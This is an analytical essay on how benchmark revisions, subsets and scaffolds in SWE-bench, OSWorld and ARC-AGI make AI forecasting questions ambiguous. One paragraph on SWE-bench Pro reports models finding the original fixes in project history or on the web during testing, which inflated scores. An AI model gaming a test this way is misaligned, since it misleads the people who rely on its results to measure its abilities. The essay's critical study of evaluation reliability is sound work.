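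With a margin of 0.2 points, the choice of tasks also matters. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 because they do not run reliably on its computers (some tests need internet access, for example). Sonnet 5's 85.2% corresponds to 426 solved tasks. If those included 14 of the 16 omitted tasks, its score on the rest would be 412 out of 484, or 85.1%. If they included 15, its score would be 411 out of 484, or 84.9%, and the answer to the market's question would change.

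Omitting 16 of the 500 tasks usually makes little difference to a model's score. Epoch AI calculates that it would move GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the most extreme case, a model that solved all the other 484 tasks and none of the 16 would score 100% instead of 96.8%.

Laboratories have also used reduced sets. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the missing tasks and went back to all 500. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores just over 75%, but its score on the full set could be from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how it does on the other 23. Anthropic also uses a subset chosen for its difficulty to test whether its models could carry out AI research. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists this subset in its contents as "SWE-bench Verified (hard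 subset)", and a resolver could mistake a score on it for a score on Verified.

Even on the same tasks, testing conditions can affect scores more than any of these omissions. One official leaderboard runs every model with the same simple software, which lets the model do little more than run commands. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% there, compared with the 80.9% that Anthropic had published.

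Epoch AI changed how it ran the benchmark on 12 February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement. It upgraded its scaffold and the computer setup for each task, raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and called the new version v2.0.0. Scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested important models, and its main graph now excludes earlier results. Three smaller updates followed, ending with v2.0.3 on 6 March, and Epoch AI expected none of them to affect existing scores.

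Version numbers such as the one in "SWE-bench Verified v2.0.0" refer to Epoch AI's setup for running the benchmark. There is no second edition of Verified with new tasks. In February, the new setup could have pushed a score on Epoch AI's graph past a forecasting question's threshold without a better model or any change to the benchmark. Epoch AI still publishes the scores but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

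### The move to SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised reporting scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built Pro on the same principle as SWE-bench but with longer tasks. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. OpenAI had found some memorised material in Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

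Scores on Pro are much lower. Anthropic and R&D World give figures on both tests for five models from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Verified | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 63.2% | 22.0 |

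A resolver who took OpenAI's advice as grounds for moving a question with a 90% threshold to Pro would have answered No in June 2026, when the answer on Verified was Yes. The five models rank in the same order on both tests, so scores on one can be roughly converted to scores on the other. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, and a straight line through the scores of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 converts that to about 82.6% on Verified, the same score Vals AI measured. The match must be partly luck, since Vals AI used its own setup and the line is based on only two models. Still, it suggests that a resolver could estimate a missing Verified score to within a few points, which would be enough to settle a question with a 95% threshold but not one with an 85% threshold.

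SWE-Bench Pro also had problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's advice the day after it was published. The post described an audit which estimated that 15–24% of Pro's tasks were unsolvable and found that some tests again required exact names that a model could not know.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The top score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so OpenAI audited them much as it had audited Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and these were reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, then a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken.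 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, four and a half months after the original recommendation.

About 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, but its ceiling may be above 70% because some of those tasks are too easy. Their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 23–25% that might reject a correct fix, which would put the ceiling at about 75–77%, below the 80.3% that Mythos 5 had already scored.

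Models can also look up answers during the test. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes programming software, in which 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions on Pro came from finding the original fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8 is 69.2%. The answer to a question about whether this model had passed 80% on Pro would therefore depend on whether the tester had blocked access to the fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped Pro because of this kind of copying before OpenAI's retraction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

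A forecasting question that used whichever benchmark OpenAI recommended would have switched to Pro in February and had no benchmark in July, because OpenAI named no replacement and asked others to build new ones. A resolver also could not remove the broken tasks and recalculate the score. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either audit, so outsiders know how many tasks it considers faulty but not which ones.

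Some questions combine several of these tests. Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* requires a public model to match Mythos Preview on three of five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro. Fable 5 beat it on both. Fable 5 also scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, above the market's threshold of 82.0%, but on version 2.1 rather than the 2.0 specified in the market's criteria. The market also counts only results on official leaderboards, so a score in Anthropic's own report might not be enough even on the right version.

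Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* (2025) has a similar rule and will use the highest score on Scale AI's public leaderboard that day. OpenAI's retraction does not affect this question, but fewer new models may appear on the leaderboard, since developers are already switching to other benchmarks. When the software company Cognition released a new programming model in November 2026, its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared eight models on five benchmarks, which did not include Verified or Pro.

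## OSWorld: a test rewritten while forecasts on it were open

OSWorld tests whether AI can do everyday tasks on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. In July 2025 its maintainers revised most of the test and put the new version at the old one's web address. More than 350 people had already forecast the top OSWorld score for the end of that year. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had also forecast a score for that summer. Neither forecast included a rule for what should happen if the test changed.

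### How OSWorld grades an agent

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024 with 369 tasks. Each task gives an AI agent an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please". The agent controls a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Linux, often with the relevant file already open. The agent sends mouse and keyboard commands, and when it stops, a script checks whether the machine is in the required state.

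An agent can use any method to complete a task. Epoch AI, which inspected every task, found that an agent could do about 15% of them just by typing commands, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes those by saying they can't be done.

The test's official page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, gives scores of 12.24% for the best model at release and 72.36% for humans. The humans were computer science students, who completed 267 of the 369 tasks. Eight tasks need a Google Drive account and may fail to load, so XLANG Lab lets testers skip them and run the other 361. A system that solves 240 of the 361 scores 66.5%, but its score on all 369 could be between 65.0% and 67.2%. The same leaderboard can include scores out of 361 and scores out of 369.

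### The July 2025 revision

XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before release. According to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), outside groups including OpenAI and Anthropic still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. A team of about ten people worked on them for about two months and published OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025.

OSWorld-Verified is an in-place revision of OSWorld, whereas SWE-bench Verified, despite the similar name, is a curated subset of a benchmark that stayed available in full. XLANG Lab calls OSWorld-Verified "an in-place upgrade", and the tasks and code are in the "same place as before". Anyone who downloaded the current version of OSWorld after that date got the new tasks.

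Most of the fixes that XLANG Lab describes should raise scores. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader now accepts the work whether or not the agent also changes the spacing of the empty line between them. In spreadsheets, the grader now ignores differences such as a dollar sign in a currency field. For e-books, it now averages several accuracy figures instead of multiplying them, so an agent that gets two parts completely right and a third completely wrong scores 67% rather than 0. XLANG Lab also replaced websites that block automated visitors. It moved one task from the ticket seller SeatGeek to a similar site, Ticketek, so that agents could attempt it again.

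Fixes to the tasks marked impossible can move scores either way. XLANG Lab had marked some tasks as impossible because it hadn't thought of a workaround, such as installing an extension to change the background of a code editor. If the maintainers reclassify such a task as possible, agents that gave up on it lose a point. If they add "using only built-in features" to the instruction, the task stays impossible, and agents that would have tried the workaround are more likely to answer, correctly, that it can't be done.

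XLANG Lab says that it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when "absolutely necessary", to preserve "score continuity". But Epoch AI concluded in its review that the July update changed most of the instructions as well as most of the graders, and that XLANG Lab has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Both accounts can be true if many of the edits were small clarifications. Removing an ambiguity can still turn a failure into a pass, and Epoch AI warns that such corrections can make models appear to have improved when they haven't. It calls the continual editing "highly atypical" for a benchmark of this type.

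About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The grader checks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task unsolvable. A pinning clause could specify OSWorld's task files as they stood on a certain day, but around 36 of the tasks would still change with the websites they use.

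### AI 2027's forecast of 65%

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. A footnote forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, "compared to 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert human". Operator was OpenAI's computer-using agent. The forecast must have referred to the original test, since the revision came almost four months later.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a LessWrong post, found in mid-July that the best score was 45.2%, about 20 points below the forecast. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that "mid-2025" was intended to mean the end of August, and apologised for not making that clear.

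The 45.2% score came from GTA1, an agent in which OpenAI's o3 model proposes several possible next actions, a judge model picks one, and another model works out where to click. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) reported the score for runs of up to 100 steps on the original test. Two weeks after the LessWrong post, XLANG Lab published results on the revised test. GTA1 with o3 scored 53.1%, and a newer agent, CoAct-1, led with 60.76%. The top score was now 4 points below the forecast, compared with 20 before. If XLANG Lab ran GTA1 under the same conditions as its developers did, about half of that change came from the revision and half from a better agent.

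The forecast therefore missed its deadline on either version, but by how much depends on the version. In early October another LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that the prediction was accurate and only weeks late. It cited scores of about 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and about 70% for an agent called Agent S3 on 3 October. Both scores were on OSWorld-Verified. A commenter, Aaron Staley, objected that "these aren't even the same benchmarks" and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the new version.

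The post's author acknowledged the oversight but maintained that the versions were interchangeable "for all intents and purposes". The revision had fixed bugs and was not meant as a new test. Claude's score had gone up, but Operator's had fallen from 38% to 31%, and skilled humans scored around 70% on both versions.

The argument about humans is weak because there was only one human study. XLANG Lab's estimate of about 72% for human performance on the revised test reuses the students' score from 2024. If better graders raise agents' scores, they would probably raise people's scores too, because some of the students must have failed tasks that had faulty graders.

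The comparison of Claude and Operator depends on how many steps each agent was allowed. A trader commenting on a Manifold market about OSWorld collected scores for agents with the same step limit. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more exact figures for OpenAI's agent on the revised test.

| System | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50–100 | 26–28% | 35.6–35.8% |
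| OpenAI's agent (Operator) | 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| OpenAI's agent (Operator) | 100 | 36% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's agent (Operator) | 200 | 38% | – |
| GTA1 with o3 | 100 on the original | 45.2% | 53.1% |

Operator scored 38% on the original OSWorld in runs of up to 200 steps, but its runs on the revised test, OSWorld-Verified, were limited to at most 100. The post's author argued that this difference was unimportant because raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps had added only 0.1 points on OSWorld-Verified. But on the original, the same increase had added 3.4 points, and raising the limit to 200 had added about two more. With equal limits, Operator scored 1.3 points lower on the revised test at 50 steps and 4.6 points lower at 100, compared with the seven-point drop given in the post.

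The remaining loss may have little to do with the tasks. XLANG Lab wrote its own software for running OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, based partly on the companies' public examples, and OpenAI's agent may have scored higher with OpenAI's own software. According to the trader, both columns at least used the same generation of model. The name alone doesn't show this, because OpenAI later rebuilt Operator on o3 and reported 42.9% on the original test. OpenAI also said then that the automatic grader had faults and that the true score should be much higher.

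The revision evidently affected agents' scores differently. Claude and GTA1 gained about eight points or more, while OpenAI's agent lost a few. At 100 steps, OpenAI's agent led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by eight points on the original test and trailed it by about four on the revised one, so the answer to a question about which scored higher would have depended on the version used. Staley was right that one version's scores can't simply be substituted for the other's, since Claude's gain is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and the forecast.

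Staley estimated that the best score on the original test in early October might be 55.6%, for GTA1 with GPT-5, and that progress was about 46% slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. The 46% figure seems to come from comparing monthly gains. The forecast rise from 38.1% to 65% in five months is about 5.4 points a month, while a rise to 55.6% in six months is about 2.9. The same calculation with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the revised test, 61.4%, gives a pace 28% slower than forecast. With Agent S3's 70%, the pace is almost exactly as forecast. Both of these calculations start from a score on one version and end with a score on the other. Using the score of an elaborate agent built around a model, instead of a model's own score, thus changed the result about as much as switching versions did.

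Staley later conceded that the evidence did not clearly show that progress was slower than forecast, after he saw in the GTA1 paper that scores on the two versions differed only somewhat. He still preferred SWE-bench Verified as a measure.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It expressed each result as a multiple of the predicted pace and found that, overall, progress on the quantitative forecasts was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In the article, the group discusses its SWE-bench Verified forecast, which it describes as surprisingly far off, but the OSWorld grade is only in a linked spreadsheet.

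### The survey question and the 70% line

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked for the best performance on OSWorld by 31 December. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when the best score was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces the background that participants saw. The background for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, said that the tasks might change and limited the question to the 40 published in August 2024. The question on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, likewise specified "the original 7" tasks. The OSWorld question did not specify which version of the tasks counted. Its background described a benchmark of 369 tasks, and the revision did not change that number.

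The same question also ran on two forecasting sites. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had only 11 forecasters, with a median forecast of 72.3% in June 2025. It was due to stay open until the end of the year, so its forecasters, unlike the survey participants, could still change their forecasts when the revised test came out. Manifold's question of the same name had traders bet on ranges such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and its rules named AI Digest as the source for the outcome.

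Soon after the revision, the trader JoshYou argued in the Manifold comments that scores on OSWorld-Verified should not count, because all earlier scores used a different standard. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey, agreed. He said the question should resolve on the organisers' best estimate of the score on the original test, and that he would probably ask XLANG Lab for a score. If none was available, he would use his best guess or resolve the question N/A. JoshYou doubted that anyone would keep running the old version. XLANG Lab had made the verified results the default on its leaderboard and moved the old ones to a separate page.

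Epoch AI's analysis of the survey first gave the outcome as 66.3%. An editor's note later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The revision also moved the outcome into the 70–80% range, to which a Manifold market resolved on 17 January 2026.

Epoch AI's note gives the two figures but no reason for the change. The organisers may have overlooked or excluded the best system at first. On 16 December, Simular (2025) announced that its Agent S, which runs several agents and chooses the best result, had scored 72.6% on OSWorld, exactly the corrected figure. The revision of the test is a less likely explanation, because it happened in July, months before either figure appeared.

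The comments on Manifold support this explanation. Traders noticed that the leaderboard had begun to show, by default, only models that work through the ordinary screen interface, which would hide systems like Agent S. They also discussed whether Agent S broke the survey's rule against grading many attempts with the answer key and keeping the best. One trader concluded that it did not, because the agent chooses among its attempts without seeing their grades.

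Simular called the test "OSWorld" in its announcement, but the score is almost certainly from the revised version, which by then had been current for more than four months. The trader who defended Agent S had also concluded that "OS-world verified counts". Lifland had planned to convert the score to the original scale, but the organisers seem not to have done so, since their figure matches Simular's to the decimal place and a converted score would be unlikely to.

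Lifland's original plan could have changed the market's outcome. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GTA1 scored about eight points higher on the revised test, and subtracting eight points from Agent S's 72.6% gives about 65%, within the 60–70% range. This is only a rough guide because OpenAI's agent scored lower on the revised test and all three systems were much weaker than Agent S. But either an estimate below 70% or an N/A resolution would have been easy to defend.

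Simular presented its score of 72.6% as the first to exceed human performance, which was 72.36%. The difference is about one task in 369, and the human score comes from students' answers on the original test. If those answers were regraded with the repaired graders, Simular's claim would depend on the test version as much as the market did.

With a clause specifying the version, like the one for Cybench, Lifland would have known which version to use, but he would still have needed a score. Hardly anyone had a reason to run the original after its maintainers replaced it, and some of the websites it relied on no longer worked.

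### OSWorld 2.0 and what "OSWorld" now means

Scores on the revised test kept rising. A commenter on the July 2025 LessWrong post had predicted that OSWorld scores might level off around 70% because the graders made fixed assumptions about changing websites. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and an agent from Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. The repairs may partly explain why the prediction failed. Epoch AI had judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so a system that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 90%, close to the agent's result, though some of the faults make tasks too easy.

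XLANG Lab released a successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, on 26 June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the old ones. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts and looking up an employee's details in an earlier report. It also has to respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the job. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites for the new test, so the tasks don't break when a real site changes its layout.

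At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, but it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. A question with a threshold between those scores would have had opposite answers on the two tests.

OSWorld 2.0 also has two scores. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for passing some. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so anyone writing a question about passing 50% on OSWorld 2.0 would need to specify which score to use. Epoch AI uses the strict score in its chart.

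By August the new test had a second release. According to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev, Anthropic reported a strict score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on that release, but with modified tasks and grading. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of other systems, and if a forecasting question specified only the release, it would be unclear whether they count.

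The name "OSWorld" could now refer to the original tasks, the revised ones or the 2026 successor. A question that names only "OSWorld" is usually best read as meaning the revised test. Epoch AI, which describes OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark, noted before its release that people still wrote plain "OSWorld" when they meant the verified version. A resolver could still apply the successor, because XLANG Lab now calls the old test "OSWorld 1.0" and the old test's page links to OSWorld 2.0 "for the latest version". For a question from before 28 July 2025, the original is the more faithful reading, but the resolver would probably have to estimate the score. A question written since June 2026 is ambiguous unless its background identifies the test by describing the tasks or giving a current score.

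Even if a question names the revised test, that test can be edited again before the question resolves. In Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, traders predict when the top score on the official leaderboard will reach 95%. The market resolves N/A if the benchmark is "substantially modified or discontinued". The release of OSWorld 2.0 did not discontinue OSWorld-Verified, whose leaderboard still had a new entry dated 1 August. But the market's rules don't define "substantially modified". XLANG Lab changed about one instruction in ten in the months after the July 2025 revision, and if it did the same in 2026, traders could reasonably disagree about whether the market should resolve N/A.

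## ARC-AGI: the same 85% line on a harder test

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made up of puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that were very hard for AI systems for years. In 2024, a contest called ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize for a score of 85%. The organisers replaced the puzzles with harder ones in March 2025 but kept the 85% threshold. An AI system passed the threshold on the old puzzles in December 2024, and another reached it on the new ones in April 2026. A forecasting question about when AI will reach "85% on ARC" therefore has two possible answers, sixteen months apart.

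### The puzzles and their replacement

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. People and AI systems get two attempts.

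*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with the original test that led to a new set of puzzles. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved only 20% of the 100 hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of possible rules until one fit the examples. Four contests also used the same 100 puzzles, and contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave a small hint about what worked.

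ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest and maintains the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The foundation removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved and enlarged each evaluation set to 120 puzzles. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each shape into the matching hole.

ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, paying each a fee plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. The average tester scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 64.2% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. But people took longer on the newer test, averaging about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

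ARC-AGI-2 is a successor version, although it contains some puzzles from the first test. ARC Prize still runs new models on both.

### The same systems on both tests

OpenAI's o3 is the usual illustration of the difference, but two systems had that name. The one that passed 85% was a preview version that ARC Prize tested in December 2024. It scored 76% with a modest amount of computing, at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% with a very large amount, at about $20,000 per puzzle. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Comparing the preview's 88% with the released model's 3% therefore mixes a change of test with a change of model.

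| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less computing | 75.7% | about 4% (estimated) |
| o3 preview, more computing | 88% | up to 15–20% (estimated) |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, winners of the 2024 contest | 53.5% | 3% |
| Average human tester | 64.2% | 60% |

ARC Prize based its estimates for the preview on the puzzles that appear in both tests. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so the table can't show which of the weaker systems did better on that test.

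Removing easy puzzles was probably only part of the reason the ARChitects' score dropped. If their program solved all 49 of the puzzles that had been solved in 2020, it solved the equivalent of 4.5 of the other 51, or about 9%. If it missed some of the 49, its score on the other 51 was higher. Removing the 49 therefore could not by itself have lowered its score below about 9%. It scored 3%, so the added puzzles must have been harder for it than the old ones that remained.

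The strongest models now score almost as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, as of November 2026. For weaker models, the answer to "Has this model reached 85% on ARC?" can still depend on the version. Of the 37 entries from June to November 2026 with scores on both tests, 18 scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-1 but below 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 89.0% and 61.3%.

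### Why 85% means something else on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games instead of grid puzzles. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

The harder test measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed on a level by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% on that level, and the maximum score is 100%. To score 85% on a level, an AI must finish it with at most about 8% more actions than the person. On the older tests, a score of 85% means solving 85% of the puzzles, however long that takes.

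Even a question that specifies ARC-AGI-3 can have two answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the software that preserves reasoning, but that the best score with the standard software was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Whether any model had reached 85% by early December therefore depended on which software counted.

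### What the Grand Prize required each year

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes 85% as the target of the first contest. The ARC Prize (2025) rules kept that target, applied it to ARC-AGI-2 and raised the prize by $100,000. In 2026 the Grand Prize no longer depended on scoring 85%. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* awarded it to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and offered a separate bonus for reaching 85%.

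| Contest | Test | Requirement for the Grand Prize | Best eligible score | Grand Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 85% | 53.5% | $600,000, unclaimed |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 85% | 24% | $700,000, unclaimed |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best write-up | 91.25% | $275,000, awarded |

To a forecaster, "the ARC Grand Prize" would have meant a different achievement in 2026 than in 2024. The test changed between those years, and the unchanged 85% threshold made that easy to overlook.

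### Two Metaculus questions with nearly the same title

The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* was about "Francois Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus". It resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced the o3 preview's scores. The question had four forecasters, and their median forecast was 8 July 2026, more than 18 months after that date.

On ARC-AGI-2, the same forecast would have looked very accurate. There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* dates the first score of 85.0% to 23 April 2026, when OpenAI reported it for GPT-5.5, only eleven weeks before the median forecast. The forecasters were predicting progress on the 2019 puzzles, so they deserve no credit for this, but it shows how much a judgement of their skill depends on the version of the test.

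The second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), opened on 1 October 2024 and was about the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmark". It was still open in February 2025, two months after the result that settled the first question. Its resolver may have wanted a score on the contest's private puzzles or a system that people could use, or may just have been slow to resolve it.

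Its 12 forecasters had a median of August 2025, almost exactly halfway between the two candidate dates, December 2024 and April 2026. The middle half of their forecast ran from February 2025 to March 2026, starting two months after the first date and ending seven weeks before the second.

December 2024 is the better answer to both questions. Neither question's title mentions the prize, and the 2019 corpus was the only one available when the second question opened. Metaculus looks for an equivalent by default when a source becomes obsolete, but that rule does not apply here because ARC Prize still publishes scores on ARC-AGI-1. Moving the second question to ARC-AGI-2 after March 2025 would also have replaced an already known answer.

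There is a reasonable argument for using the harder test. Someone who asked about 85% in 2024 probably wanted to know when AI would reason about new problems as well as people do, and brute-force search could solve nearly half of the old hidden puzzles. The average tester's score barely differs between the versions, so 85% is about as far above an ordinary person's score on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. But the weakness of the old puzzles was part of what forecasters had to judge. The 2020 results were years old by 2024, and a forecaster who knew about them had good reason to predict an earlier date.

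Even on the first version of the test, the o3 result did not settle every question about 85%. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, created by Ryan Greenblatt, allowed commercial models but limited the cost of a whole run to roughly $10,000. Its option for 1 January 2025 resolved No. A commenter pointed out that o3 had passed 85% but at far too high a cost. The run that scored 88% cost about $20,000 per puzzle, twice the market's limit for a whole run.

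### Pfau's market and the dataset of 2024

Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, attracted 202 traders. Its rules required at least 85% on the private set of Chollet's corpus. Pfau wrote that if the organisers changed the prize, "this question will not change. The bar will remain >=85% performance".

That sentence covers a new threshold better than it covers new puzzles, but the organisers kept the 85% and replaced the puzzles. Like the original, ARC-AGI-2 is Chollet's and has a private set. "This question will not change" favours the old puzzles, but a trader who wanted the new ones could point out that the stated threshold had not changed.

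The organisers had announced their plans for ARC-AGI-2 by December 2024, as The Decoder reported. One trader on Pfau's market hoped that the contest's fine print had allowed for a harder set, because otherwise the switch "feels really unfair" to people who had put a lot of work into solutions. Traders who had bought Yes because of scores on the old puzzles had a similar problem.

The market's title later gained the words "(v1, 2024 dataset)", which made clear what puzzles counted. But from March 2025, ARC Prize paid only for results on ARC-AGI-2, so a team that could score 85% on the old private set no longer had a contest in which to prove it or a prize to claim. Companies' models couldn't be tested on the private set, because it is only for programs that run without internet access.

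Traders seem to have understood this. Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* shows the relabelled market at 7%, and a market that names no version, on whether the Grand Prize would be claimed before January 2026, at 5%. If traders had thought the relabelled market was about what AI could do, its price should have been much higher, since the best contest programs had scored over 50% on the old puzzles and about 3% on the new ones.

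ARC Prize announced in December 2025 that the Grand Prize remained unclaimed. No team had won it in 2024 either, so the answer to the question in Pfau's title was No for both sets of puzzles.

### A market that followed the prize

By contrast, the main rule of Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* requires a winning submission with at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor". Under a second rule, if the test or the threshold later changes, resolution depends on the first payout of "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or a binding public commitment to pay it.

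The two rules conflict if the organisers award the Grand Prize for something other than scoring 85%, as they planned to do in 2026. An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promised the grand prize to the top score, whatever it was, because this was the test's last year in the contest. The later version gave it to the best write-up. If the best score had been 60%, the market would have resolved No under the main rule, but Yes under the second as soon as the prize was paid. A trader could have argued for Yes on the day the contest rules came out, since they amounted to a public commitment to pay somebody.

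Traders may not have noticed the change. One who bet on No with eight months left put the chance of Yes at about 12%, arguing that the best contest score was 24% and the prize required 85%. The trader did not discuss whether the Grand Prize still depended on that score.

The forecast of progress was wrong too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran an open-source model offline on four graphics processors and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on the private set, with Yi-Chia Chen first at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the Grand Prize. The market should therefore resolve Yes under either of the conflicting rules.

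The main rule uses "or", so a win on ARC-AGI-2 is enough for Yes. The only argument left for No is that ARC-AGI-3 may be the designated successor, in which case its prize may be the one that counts. Nobody won the ARC-AGI-3 contest's $700,000 Grand Prize, and the best entry scored 72.56%. No would have been a defensible outcome if the creator had written that a successor would replace ARC-AGI-2. The same issue could return in any market that runs into 2027, because ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early that year.

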